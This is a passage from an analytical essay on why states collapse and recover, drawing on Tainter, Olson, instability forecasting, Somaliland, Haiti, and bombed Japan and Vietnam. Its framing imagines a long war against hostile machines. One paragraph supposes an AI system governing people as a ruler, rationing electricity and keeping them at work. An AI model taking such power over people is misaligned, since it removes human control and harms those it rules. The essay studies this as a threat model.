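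Rome is Tainter's main example. Early conquests paid for themselves with loot and tribute. Later emperors had long borders to defend and little left to conquer, so they put less and less silver in the coins they paid their soldiers with, until by the 260s there was hardly any. Diocletian and Constantine saved the empire for a time with a larger army, a larger bureaucracy and heavier taxes. Tainter thought these measures wore out the farmers who paid for them, some of whom abandoned their land or didn't much care when the barbarians arrived.

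Tainter's argument is close to the reverse of Tilly's. Tilly saw new tax offices as a gain in strength, while Tainter would compare what the next office costs with what it brings in. Both could be right at different stages of the same war. In the first years of its war, Ukraine's government could gain a lot of revenue by closing exemptions and raising one levy. A tenth round of such measures would probably bring in much less.

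Critics usually object that the claim is very hard to test. To show falling returns, a researcher has to measure both complexity and its benefits, and neither has an agreed unit. Counting officials gives the same weight to one who prevents a famine and one who stamps forms. Benefits are even harder to measure, because the main benefit of an army may be an invasion that never happens. A researcher can always find some spending that looks wasteful after a collapse, and can say that a society that survived found a better return somewhere. Tainter and two colleagues later found that patents per inventor in the United States had fallen by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, but that is a measurement of research and only weak evidence about states.

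The Byzantine Empire's survival in the seventh century suggests that a state under pressure can sometimes save itself by doing less, provided that it keeps the few functions it can't do without. The empire had lost about half its territory to Arab armies and could no longer pay its soldiers properly. Tainter argues that it survived by becoming simpler, giving soldiers land to live off, cutting its administration and letting much of its urban life go. Historians disagree about how much of this was planned and when the land grants began.

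### Which conditions would hold against machines

A conflict with machines would probably create the sense of danger that Herbst thought made people accept taxes and feel like a nation. This might take time, since people would first have to believe that a machine was attacking them. The government might also be partly responsible for the danger. Tilly compared states to protection rackets, in which someone creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. A government that had paid for the AI systems, ignored warnings about them and then raised taxes to fight them would closely fit that description.

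Rich countries would also meet Centeno's condition that authority should exist before the war, because they already have excellent tax offices, courts and statistics. But they run these on computers, which the enemy could attack, so a state might lose the means of collecting taxes just when it needed more revenue. It could still take food, fuel, vehicles and labour directly, as early European rulers did. Without databases, soldiers and officials will requisition less fairly, and people who can see that their neighbours have given less will resist. States that rely less on computers may find it easier to switch to requisitioning.

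A state fighting a long war needs something left to tax. In most European wars, the fighting ruined some provinces while others went on farming and trading, as western Ukraine did after 2022. A machine enemy with access to networks everywhere might disrupt every province, unless it spared the factories and power stations for its own use. In that case a government might keep its tax base for as long as the enemy found it useful.

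Foreign money would be scarce if every country were under attack. The African evidence suggests that governments without it try harder to tax their own people, so losing that money might make some states stronger. But this took years, and their tax offices were not being destroyed. Ukraine had to find a very large sum within months. Losing foreign money would probably break more states than it strengthened, at least early on.

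The bargain between rulers and ruled depends on rulers needing people's work, money and service. Rulers might need these much less if loyal machines did the fighting. As long as a government can't trust its machines and has to use human soldiers and repair crews, the bargain should hold. It might even favour the public, because someone like an electrician who can restart a substation by hand would be in a strong position to bargain.

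Victory is the hardest condition to judge. If wartime taxes stay legitimate because the state won, a conflict without a clear end would make them harder to justify. A hostile program can't sign a surrender, and nobody could be sure that its last copy was gone, so governments would be asking people to keep paying for a war that might already be won.

Tainter thought that a state with strong neighbours couldn't stay collapsed for long, because one of them would take it over. Collapse required a power vacuum, so he expected that in a world full of states the next collapse would have to happen everywhere at once. He was wrong about Somalia, which stayed collapsed without a neighbour taking it over because, as Herbst explained, states no longer annex weak ones. The prospect of simultaneous collapse is more troubling. If machines exhausted many countries together, no stronger neighbour would be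 left to absorb the failed ones.

### A model that forecasts instability

If these conditions decide which states break, researchers should be able to measure them and predict which states are in danger. The most successful attempt came from the Political Instability Task Force, formerly the State Failure Task Force. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues studied every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. They counted 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an episode began in about 1.9 percent of country-years.

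"Instability" here is much broader than state collapse. It covers civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, mass killings of an ethnic or political group, and "adverse regime changes", which are mostly sharp turns towards autocracy but also include the collapse of central authority, as in Somalia. About half of the episodes (71) combined several of these. Of the rest, 44 were adverse regime changes alone, 13 were ethnic wars, 12 were revolutionary wars, and one was a mass killing of political opponents.

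Because such events are rare, the researchers borrowed a method from medicine. They took the 117 onsets for which they had good data from two years earlier and matched each with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time, for 351 controls. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for instance, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three stable African countries in the same year. They repeated this with three different random sets of controls and got nearly the same results.

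The researchers tried many possible causes and kept four. Three are infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and official discrimination against a minority. The fourth is the type of regime, which has five categories. A full autocracy represses political participation and has no real contest for power. A full democracy has free elections and well-established participation. The other three are partial autocracies, partial democracies with "factionalism", and partial democracies without it. Factionalism means that politics is a winner-take-all struggle between hostile blocs.

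| Condition two years before | Compared with | Odds of instability multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 17.8 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10.2 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Fewer than four | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
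| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9 to 14.9 |
| Official discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

The range for full democracy includes 1, so the data don't show that democracies are any less stable than dictatorships. Some of the other ranges are very wide, and the figure for neighbours is based on only 11 of the onsets.

With these four variables, the model correctly classified slightly more than 80 percent of both the unstable and the stable cases two years in advance. Four years in advance, it was right about 75 percent of the time. A well-known rival model based on income, population, terrain and similar factors was right about 71 percent of the time on the same data. Once Goldstone and colleagues had included the type of regime, variables such as ethnic diversity, inflation and oil exports added nothing useful.

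James Vreeland objected that the measure of factionalism includes some political violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When the researchers added separate measures of unrest, the effect of factionalism hardly changed. They think the outcome depends on the relationship between political leaders, because a united and competent government can beat almost any rebellion. If so, a country whose parties already treated each other as enemies when a conflict with machines began would be vulnerable even if it were rich.

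### Why most of the alarms are false

Eighty percent accuracy sounds as though four warnings in five would come true, but the true share is far lower because instability is so rare. Take 1,000 country-years. At a rate of 1.9 percent, instability will begin in 19 of them, and a model that is right 80 percent of the time will catch about 15. In the other 981 nothing happens, but the model will be wrong about 20 percent of these and raise an alarm in 196. That makes 211 alarms, of which 15 are right:

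(0.8 × 0.019) / (0.8 × 0.019 + 0.2 × 0.981) ≈ 0.07

About 7 percent of alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the model would need to be about 98 percent accurate.

The researchers' own test gave almost the same result. They went back and forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data, counting the riskiest fifth of countries as alarms. Instability began 21 times, 18 of them in the riskiest fifth. But that fifth also included 233 country-years in which no instability began, so only 18 of 251 alarms, or 7 percent, were right.

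The model is still useful, because a 7 percent risk is nearly four times the average and could help a government decide where to send diplomats. Some of the false alarms were also early warnings. A country that stays on the list for five years before its civil war starts counts as several mistakes and one success. But a warning that is wrong thirteen times out of fourteen is too unreliable to justify evacuating an embassy or declaring an emergency. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal, says that such models have helped to sound alarms but not to develop plans for a crisis.

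Alarms about state collapse would be wrong even more often, because the task force had found so few cases. If we generously assume twenty cases in 7,500 country-years and the same 80 percent accuracy, 1,000 country-years would produce about two correct alarms and 199 false ones, so roughly 1 percent of the alarms would be right.

The accuracy hasn't lasted either. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model over a longer period and found that its performance varied a lot. It did best in 1995–2004, the same years the original researchers had used for their test, and relatively poorly afterwards. The uprisings that began in the Arab world in late 2010 hit autocracies that the model had rated safe, but they explain only part of the decline. Models of armed conflict and of nonviolent uprisings had similar trouble. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude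 that the causes of instability change over time, and that predicting instability well doesn't prove a model has identified them.

Another approach is to study how a collapse happens once it has started. Johais, Bayer and Lambach (2020), in *How do states collapse?*, work towards a model of causal mechanisms, the steps by which one event leads to the next. In Afghanistan, for example, shortages caused local surrenders, which persuaded other units that the war was lost. Governments can't use an account like this to predict which country will collapse next, but they can use it to see where they could interrupt the sequence. Some of the steps might be the same when the pressure comes from a machine. But with so few collapses to study, a researcher can find a convincing sequence in each one without knowing which steps were necessary.

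### A shock that strikes every country

A forecasting model of the Goldstone type would have particular difficulty with a worldwide attack, because it is built by comparing each unstable country with stable ones in the same region and year. This sensibly removes differences between periods that could distort the results, but it also removes anything that affects every country in a region at the same time. If machines attacked all of them in one year, the comparison would leave out the effect the countries shared.

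The model estimates how countries compare with one another. Suppose that one country has a 0.5 percent risk of instability and another has a 10 percent risk, and that a global shock multiplies every country's odds by 20. The risks become about 9 and 69 percent. The model would still rank the countries correctly, but its forecast of how many states would fall would be far too low.

Even the ranking of countries by risk might change. The model treats low infant mortality as a sign of safety because rich, well-run countries have it. Those countries also depend most on electronic payments, automated ports and a continuous supply of electricity. The model has no variable for this dependence, because it hardly ever brought down a government between 1955 and 2003. It also has no variable for attack by an outside power. The list of episodes includes Czechoslovakia in 1968, when Soviet tanks ended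 the country's political reforms, but data on infant mortality or minorities there could not have predicted the invasion.

The variable for neighbours would also be misleading, because it counts fighting only when it affects at least four bordering countries. Only 77 of the 160 countries in the data had that many neighbours in 2003. If fighting broke out everywhere, the model would raise its estimate for landlocked countries in the middle of a continent but not for Japan or Britain, even though a network attack doesn't need a land border.

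Another difficulty is that the model uses yearly data and forecasts two years ahead, while an attack by software could unfold in days. It also leaves out countries where instability has already begun, because it was meant to forecast the start of instability. In a long machine conflict, most countries might be in that position after the first year. Their governments would need to know whether they could last until the fifth year, which the model does not estimate.

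A government can learn something about how it would withstand a long war by testing its systems beforehand. Banking regulators ask each bank to show what would happen to it if house prices fell by a third, and make the weak ones hold more capital. They do this without trying to predict the date of the next crash. A state could similarly switch off a region's payment and tax systems for a weekend, with plenty of notice, and find out how many soldiers, nurses and pensioners could still get their money.

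## Who governs where the state has gone

When a state stops working, somebody usually takes over at least part of its job. Clan elders, religious courts and militias did so in Somalia after 1991, and the tribal government at Gray Horse does so in the novel *Robopocalypse*. Some of these authorities protect people, while others terrorise them. The best-known explanation for this difference is from the American economist Mancur Olson, who wondered why anyone would prefer a bandit who robs them every year to one who robs them and leaves.

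### Bandits who move on and bandits who stay

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) describes China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army against bandits, defeating the large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next band would take it. People who expect to lose whatever they produce soon stop producing, and then there is little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more over the years by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to keep working. He also has a reason to protect them, since he can't tax them if they are killed.

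Suppose an armed band reaches a village that has just brought in 100 sacks of grain. If the band takes them all, the villagers flee and it gets nothing in later years. Now suppose the leader announces a tax and keeps to it, and each percentage point of tax discourages the villagers enough to shrink later harvests by one sack. At 40 percent, later harvests are 60 sacks and he collects 24. At 50 percent he collects 25, and at 60 percent he collects 24 again, so he chooses 50 percent. That brings him 50 sacks this year, because the grain is already in, and 25 in each later year. After three harvests he has 100 sacks, the same as from looting, and after the fourth he has more.

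A leader who expects to stay for only two harvests should therefore loot the village, and one who expects to stay for ten should tax it. The same arithmetic applies to a leader who wants to stay but may lose the village to a rival. If s is the chance each year that he keeps it for another year, the taxes he can expect after this year are:

25(s + s² + s³ + …) = 25s/(1 − s)

These have to make up for the 50 sacks he gives up now by not looting, which requires s to be at least two-thirds. If a rival has more than a one-in-three chance of taking the village each year, the leader does better to take everything at once.

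Olson also worked out how much a settled ruler would spend on the public. A ruler who takes half the harvest gets half of any increase in it, so he will pay for something only if it adds at least two sacks for every sack it costs. He would spend 10 sacks on guards who raised the harvest by 30, because he would collect 15 more. He wouldn't spend 10 on a ditch that raised it by 15, because he would collect only 7.5 more, even though the village would gain overall.

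The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson treats such rulers almost as profit-maximisers, and he gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson did accept that dictators spend much of what they collect on armies and prestige. But a ruler with an ideology or a grudge may also destroy people he could have taxed, and a long reign gives him more time to do it.

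Olson thought that only small groups could do without a bandit. In a band of 50 or 100, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, so it has reason to make sacrifices for peace. In a population of a million, each person who helped would make the whole sacrifice and receive about a millionth of the gain. He wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that made peace through an agreement among its individual members.

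### Two villages in Colombia

In Olson's account the villagers can do little except pay. The political scientist Ana Arjona found that they can sometimes bargain. Her book *Rebelocracy* compares Librea and Zama (both invented names), two villages less than two kilometres apart in the Colombian Andes. The FARC guerrillas controlled both for about twelve years. In Librea they settled quarrels between neighbours, handled divorces and inheritances, and decided what the shops could sell and when people had to go home. In Zama people had to follow some of the FARC's rules, such as not talking to the Colombian army, but their own leaders went on judging disputes and holding meetings.

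Arjona calls close rule like Librea's "rebelocracy" and light rule like Zama's "aliocracy", meaning rule by others. She uses "disorder" for places where people don't know what to expect from the armed group. In her theory, disorder appears when a group cares mainly about the present. This happens when its fighters are undisciplined or when it is competing with other armed groups, and sometimes during peace negotiations. A group that expects to stay prefers to run everything. But if people already have effective ways of settling disputes that they see as legitimate, they can threaten to resist together, and the group accepts lighter rule.

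To test this, Arjona reconstructed the wartime history of 74 communities from surveys, interviews and workshops, with fieldwork between 2004 and 2012. The method depends on what people remembered and felt safe saying while the war continued. But comparing neighbouring villages under the same guerrillas rules out the rebels' ideology as an explanation for the differences between them.

Close rule by armed groups isn't always worse for people's livelihoods. Ibáñez, Arjona and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Economic Legacies of Rebel Rule*, found that households coped better with bad weather after the war where armed groups had governed closely than where they had interfered little or not at all. The researchers link this to infrastructure the groups had improved and disputes they had settled. The groups may also have chosen to govern places that had better prospects anyway.

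### Somaliland's conferences

Somaliland, the north-western part of Somalia and a former British protectorate, declared independence in May 1991 at a clan conference in the town of Burao. But in 1992 militias that had been allies against Barre fought one another in Burao and over the port of Berbera. Clan elders arranged a ceasefire, then met in Borama from January to May 1993.

At Borama, 150 elders voted on behalf of their clans. They made each clan responsible for the militia in its own area, chose a civilian, Mohamed Ibrahim Egal, as president, and gave elders a permanent upper house in parliament. Fighting broke out again in 1994, and another conference settled it in 1997. Somaliland later moved to elections, and in 2003 a presidential candidate who lost by 80 votes in the official count did not take up arms. But the arrangement has limits. In 2023 Somaliland's army lost the eastern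 city of Las Anod after months of fighting against local clans that wanted to belong to Somalia.

Somaliland had far too many people for the kind of voluntary agreement Olson described, but a group of 150 elders is not much larger than a hunting band. Each elder could make promises on behalf of thousands because clan members depended on one another for protection and for paying compensation after a killing. The conferences suggest that a large population can make peace by agreement if it already consists of groups whose leaders can keep their promises.

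The need for money also pushed the government towards bargaining. No other country recognised Somaliland for more than thirty years, which cut it off from most foreign loans and aid to governments. Egal borrowed from local traders to pay militiamen who gave up their weapons, and relied on customs duties from Berbera. The political scientist Nicholas Eubank has argued that this dependence on local taxpayers made the government more accountable.

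Somaliland's government remained small. In *Better off stateless*, Leeson (2007) notes that private firms supplied many public services, most law was customary, and officials had trouble raising taxes. He doubts that Somaliland was a state. Somaliland had better access to water and sanitation than Somalia as a whole but higher maternal mortality. Its success by these measures was modest, but it gave most of its people a long period of peace.

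### Gangs in Haiti

Haiti's state has failed in Rotberg's sense but hasn't collapsed, because it still has a prime minister, ministries and a police force. Gangs govern much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Human Rights Watch put their share of the city at about 90 percent (ABC Color's *HRW denuncia el deterioro de la prolongada crisis multidimensional en Haití* (2026)). In March 2026 the United Nations human rights office said one in four Haitians lived under gang control (Africanews' *Haitian PM says gang suppression force is making an impact in Port-au-Prince* (2026)).

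Most of the capital's gangs belong to Viv Ansanm ("living together"), a coalition that former enemies formed in 2023. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, found in *Viv Ansanm* (2024) that the gangs' truce greatly reduced the fighting and let them concentrate on making money. ABC Color's *Cinco fuerzas nacionales y extranjeras enfrentan a las bandas armadas en Haití* (2026) gives an estimate of 12,000 to 20,000 members, about 3,000 of them heavily armed.

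The coalition does some of a government's work, taxing movement, rationing services and settling disputes, according to Chatham House. The UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026) describes how some gangs have paid for funerals and for the treatment of residents hurt in security operations. They also use residents as human shields, recruit children and commit mass rape. After police operations in one district, a gang killed 22 residents it suspected of helping the police.

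The largest known source of income for Haiti's gangs is extorting trade. GI-TOC's *From criminal governance to community fragmentation* (2025), a brief by a research group on organised crime, cites a Haitian government estimate that they make $60 million to $75 million a year from container transport alone. Gangs have also charged travellers about $380 to use the main road south through the district of Martissant, and have sometimes fired on vehicles at random, according to El Nuevo Día's *Haití lanza operativo para expulsar a pandillas de corredor crucial* (2026).

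Olson's argument seems to fail here. The gangs have stayed for years, and their coalition faces few criminal rivals in the capital, yet they do a lot of damage to the people they rule. One reason may be that they don't live mainly off what residents produce. Containers, ransoms and money that relatives send from abroad will keep arriving for a while even if the neighbourhood gets poorer, so a gang loses little by ruining a local shopkeeper. Where several gangs share a road, each can also set a high toll without caring how much traffic the others lose as a result.

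The gangs' future is uncertain too. Fighting between members of the coalition killed at least 78 people in two days in May, and armed violence killed 4,595 people in Haiti from January to October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (2026). By November, five forces were attacking the gangs, including private contractors and more than 2,000 soldiers from El Salvador. In early December, Salvadoran and Haitian forces retook a power facility and the coastguard headquarters in Carrefour, a suburb that gangs had held for more than two years (Africanews' *Salvadoran forces in Haiti secure critical infrastructure from gangs* (2026)). By Olson's and Arjona's reasoning, this pressure should make gang leaders take what they can now.

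The campaign against the gangs has been deadly. The Korea Herald's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting to crackdown* cites a UN count of 5,519 deaths between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, at least 3,497 of them in anti-gang operations. That figure includes gang members and civilians. Police rely on armed neighbourhood brigades to hold ground. GI-TOC thinks several areas would probably have fallen to the gangs without the brigades, but points out that many of today's gangs began as community defence groups.

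| | Somaliland in the 1990s | Haiti in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Clans expected to go on living beside one another | Gang leaders face drones, troops and betrayal |
| Rival groups | Two rounds of fighting, then shared power | An uneasy coalition fighting five forces and local brigades |
| Inherited institutions | Elders and customary law that people already accepted | Gangs that politicians and businessmen had used for their own ends |
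| Outside money | Little foreign aid; loans and duties from local traders | Port traffic, smuggling, ransoms and remittances |

With two cases and four differences, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The difference in how the money was raised is easy to overlook because both places depended on a port and on money from relatives abroad. Egal had to persuade traders to lend, and they could refuse, whereas a lorry driver at a gang's checkpoint has to pay the toll and has no say in how the gang spends it.

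### Whether people are worse off

The strongest case that people can gain from losing their state comes from southern and central Somalia, where there was less government than in Somaliland. Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare for the whole country in Barre's last years and in the early 2000s. Fourteen had improved, two had worsened, access to water was unchanged, and the income figures were too unreliable to judge.

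| Measure | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 46 years | 48.5 years |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Babies with low birth weight | 16% | 0.3% |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |

Leeson's explanation is that Barre's government took far more than it gave. By the end of the 1980s, it spent less than 1 percent of national income on economic and social services. Trade revived after the government fell. The value of cattle sales at one large Kenyan border market was two and a half times as high in 2000 as in 1991.

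The choice of years favours this conclusion. The later period leaves out 1991 and 1992, when war and famine killed about 300,000 people, as Leeson acknowledges. If about 350,000 children were born each year, the fall in infant mortality would save about 13,000 lives a year. Even if the collapse caused the whole fall, it would take some 23 years to save as many people as had died. This estimate is crude because it counts only infants, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on leaving out the worst years. The earlier period is also a low standard for comparison, because civil war had started in the north in 1988 and the government was already falling apart.

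He also checked whether Somalia had simply improved along with its neighbours. It did better than they did on most of the measures he could compare, but Ethiopia, which had a government, did better on life expectancy and infant mortality. In Kenya life expectancy fell by almost 16 percent, probably because of AIDS, so doing better than Kenya is little evidence about the effects of statelessness. Somalia's telephone lines multiplied more than twelvefold, but from almost nothing.

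The records are also unreliable, because nobody was collecting national statistics, and some of the figures can't be right. The recorded low-birth-weight rate of 0.3 percent, for example, is far below that of any rich country. If that number is wrong, more plausible figures may be wrong too.

Support from abroad raised incomes in Somalia both before and after the state collapsed, which complicates the comparison. Aid came to 58 percent of national income in the mid-1980s and about 9 percent later, so Barre's Somalia looked richer than its own economy could have made it. Aid had also paid for almost all schooling, which may explain why enrolment fell. After the collapse, the United Nations brought in large amounts of relief in 1993 and 1994, and Somalis abroad sent home a great deal of money. Leeson argues that remittances grew partly because the government that had restricted them was gone.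 But the senders earned their wages in countries with working states and banks, so stateless Somalia depended on governments elsewhere.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp makes a similar argument about all of history. He calls large societies built on domination "Goliaths", and thinks they arise where rulers can seize stored food, monopolise weapons and stop people from leaving. If such a ruler falls, ordinary people no longer have to pay him taxes. Kemp says people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell (Kilian, 2025, in *The Cost of Greatness*).

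Height is a doubtful measure of how well people lived. In 2019 the historian Willem Jongman and two colleagues found that Romans had grown shorter as the population rose, even though their diet improved. The researchers attributed this to the diseases of a crowded, well-connected empire. If so, people may have grown taller later because there were fewer of them and they travelled less. Also, the skeletons of people who grew up after a collapse can't show what happened to those who died in it.

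In his Peace Magazine review *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Stephen Harold Riggins notes that Kemp knows almost everyone who lived in these societies is missing from the record. The surviving texts may exaggerate the disaster because they come mostly from elites, who had the most to lose, but the lack of accounts from the poor isn't evidence that the poor were content. Riggins also mentions the criticism that Kemp exaggerates the benefits of collapse.

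Kemp warns that a modern collapse would probably last longer and do more harm than any before, according to the summary on Penguin Random House's *Goliath's Curse* page. A Roman farmer who stopped paying taxes still had his field, but most people now live in towns and can't grow their own food. The German blackout study found that shops there would run out of food within days. Kemp's warning is consistent with his history, because people who would be better off without a ruler who takes a third of the crop could still die if their water company stopped working.

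Haitians have seen few of the benefits that Leeson and Kemp describe. As the government lost territory, people there had to pay several new tax collectors and got fewer services. In January 2026, only 37 of the capital's 100 health facilities were fully working, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Haiti. Whether people gain when a state loses control seems to depend on how much it took from them, how much it provided, and who replaces it.

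### Local rulers under attack from machines

Some local government could survive a war with machines because it needs little equipment. The elders at Borama needed a place to meet, food, and people willing to carry messages. A village court can work without electricity, and hackers can't alter an agreement that everyone present remembers. These arrangements are much better for settling disputes over land and killings than for running a hospital.

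Haiti provides some evidence of how local rulers behave under attack from the air. The government and its contractors have used explosive drones against gangs there since about March 2025. The UN Panel of Experts on Haiti reports that gang leaders stopped appearing in public and on social media, and came to feel safer in crowded Carrefour. Gangs spread into remote areas. When security forces attacked gang checkpoints, the gangs set up hidden ones and tightened their control of the offices where people collect remittances. They also used the civilian deaths from drone strikes to strengthen their control over residents. By March 2026 no gang territory had been fully retaken.

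Rulers under attack may keep their power but govern worse, because a leader in hiding is hard to petition and travellers can't plan for a toll at a hidden checkpoint. But in Haiti people choose the drones' targets, there are few drones, and money still comes in from abroad. A machine enemy might strike far more often and have no reason to spare a crowded suburb.

It might also attack large settlements, which make government affordable because one court, clinic and grain store can serve thousands of people who live close together. In the village example, a court that costs 100 sacks a year needs the taxes of four villages. If machines attacked every sizeable settlement and the villagers scattered into hamlets a quarter of the size, the court would need the taxes of sixteen hamlets, and more collectors to travel between them. The scattered groups might be small enough to keep order by agreement,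 as Olson expected, but they couldn't support a surgeon or make a transformer.

Constant destruction would lead rulers to plan less far ahead even if they had no human rivals. If machines were likely to destroy more than a third of villages each year, and the bandit in the village had somewhere safer to go, he would have the same reason to take everything at once as if a competitor were likely to end his rule.

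Safe places would also expose people to domination, which Kemp thinks is hardest when people can leave. A valley with its own hydroelectric plant and good cover might attract refugees from a whole region, and whoever controlled it could demand almost anything from people who had nowhere else to live. Its people would be best protected if they had a council or court they trusted before the refugees and armed men arrived, as in Zama.

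The substitute authority could be an AI system. If it needed people to mine, repair power lines or unload ships, it would have Olson's reasons for feeding them and keeping order among them, whatever its other goals, until robots could do the work. It could ration electricity much as Viv Ansanm rations services.

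## What makes the damage last

Local rulers may keep a valley fed for years without the state returning. But even a long absence doesn't show that the state is permanently gone, because ten years after a collapse, a country that will recover in another ten can look exactly like one that never will.

### Long collapse and permanent collapse

A collapse can last for decades without being permanent. Somalia had no central government for more than twenty years and then got a weak one, even though every attempt to rebuild had failed as of 2005. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls a collapse of civilisation irreversible only if the survivors have permanently lost the conditions they need to restore enough capacity for a viable future. Failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove this, so anyone who claims permanence has to explain what would keep preventing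 recovery. A low estimated chance of recovery doesn't prove it either, because an estimate describes how uncertain the forecasters are, and unlikely recoveries sometimes happen.

A country can recover from a conflict with machines without restoring its old order. It might have a new constitution, fewer computers and half its former income, and still have a working government that people can replace.

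The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a summary of a 2019 paper by Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors, sorts the long-term future into four types: civilisation stays about the same, collapses in a catastrophe, changes fundamentally through technology, or expands beyond Earth. These categories suit questions about millions of years but are too coarse for a government, because a collapse that lasts fifty years and one that never ends both start out as catastrophes. The institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* reports that researchers have mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes and neglected what happens to the survivors. The best evidence on recovery therefore comes from countries after ordinary wars.

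### Bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. In a 2002 study of Japan's 303 larger cities, the economists Davis and Weinstein found that the typical bombed city had regained its former relative size by 1960. They measured how far deaths and destroyed buildings had slowed each city's growth between 1940 and 1947, and compared that loss with its growth afterwards. The two would have been unrelated if the damage had been permanent. When they also allowed for how fast each city had grown before the war, about three-quarters of the loss had gone by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

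Even Hiroshima, where the bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier growth trend. Government money for rebuilding explains little of this recovery, since it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities. Within Tokyo, however, Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* links the firebombing to slightly worse social and economic outcomes decades later.

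Vietnam was a harder test because it was much poorer. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts. About 70 percent of the bombs and other munitions fell on a tenth of the districts, and in Quang Tri province only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Heavily bombed districts might have differed from others before the war, so Miguel and Roland also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel to estimate the effect of bombing. The heaviest bombing fell near that line, which diplomats had chosen in 1954 as the border between North and South for reasons that had little to do with local economies.

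Miguel and Roland found no lasting effect of the bombing on poverty, consumption, literacy, electricity supply or population density by 2002. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but they then grew faster than the rest. The researchers later published a *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* because they had misplaced districts and provinces when converting map coordinates. The study relies on distance from a line, so this mistake means its exact figures deserve less weight than the general pattern.

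Miguel and Roland give several reasons for the recovery. Much of the bombing hit forest and farmland, which grew back. North Vietnam had dispersed its factories and schools, and up to half a million people worked on repairs. After the war, the government sent extra money to the damaged areas. Between 1981 and 1985, state investment per person was 31 percent higher in the more heavily bombed provinces than in the others. In their model, a poor region may be unable to save enough to rebuild by itself, but a government with some capital to spare can lift one region out of poverty and then use the proceeds to help the next.

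This depends on having a government and regions with resources to spare. About 80 percent of the Japanese cities were virtually untouched, and most Vietnamese districts received relatively few bombs. If machines damaged every region at once, no unharmed region could pay to rebuild the others. Both studies also compare places within one country, so neither can measure how far the war set back the country as a whole. In 2005 income per person was about $3,300 in Vietnam and $8,700 in Thailand, though the war is only one of many possible reasons for the difference.

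South Vietnam had governed many of the bombed districts, but it ceased to exist in 1975. The North, whose institutions were intact, took over its territory and did the rebuilding. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used small rounding differences in the American targeting formula to study the effects of bombing during the war. They found that it weakened local government, reduced civic activity outside the communist movement and increased the insurgents' activity. South Vietnam's local institutions did not recover as the rice fields did.

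### Iraq after 2003

In Iraq, the occupying power deliberately dismantled institutions. American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003, and looters then gutted most of the ministries in Baghdad. On 16 May Paul Bremer, the American head of the occupation authority, barred the four highest ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public-sector jobs. A week later he dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the security services.

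The army alone had numbered nearly 400,000. Estimates of how many people were purged from civilian jobs range from about 30,000 to 100,000, and many of them were schoolteachers. Ministries lost the staff who knew how things worked, and trained men with weapons lost their pay and standing. Some of the dismissed officers joined the insurgency, and a few later held senior posts in the group that became Islamic State.

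Iraq's economy recovered from the 2003 invasion much faster than its institutions did. Output fell by more than a third that year but regained most of the loss in 2004, helped by oil exports. The army took far longer to rebuild, though the United States spent more than $20 billion on the new security forces. In June 2014 Islamic State fighters took Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, from a much larger government force, and several army divisions dissolved. That November the prime minister said an investigation had found 50,000 soldiers who existed only on the payroll. The damage lasted for years but was not permanent, since the government recaptured Mosul in 2017.

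Bremer and his advisers replied that the army had already dissolved itself. Its soldiers had gone home, looters had stripped the barracks, and recalling the old officers might have provoked a revolt among Shia and Kurdish Iraqis, whom the army had attacked. Their argument is partly convincing, but a government can keep paying soldiers who have gone home and recall the units it needs. The occupation authority did begin paying former soldiers a few weeks later, after protests.

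Iraq differed from post-war Japan in many other ways, including years of sanctions and a deep sectarian division, so the two orders can't explain everything that followed. Dissolving an army doesn't always lead to disorder. The Allies abolished Japan's armed forces in 1945, but they let Japanese officials run the demobilisation and governed through the existing ministries. Albania's soldiers deserted in 1997, but the country restored order within months because people could elect a government they were willing to obey.

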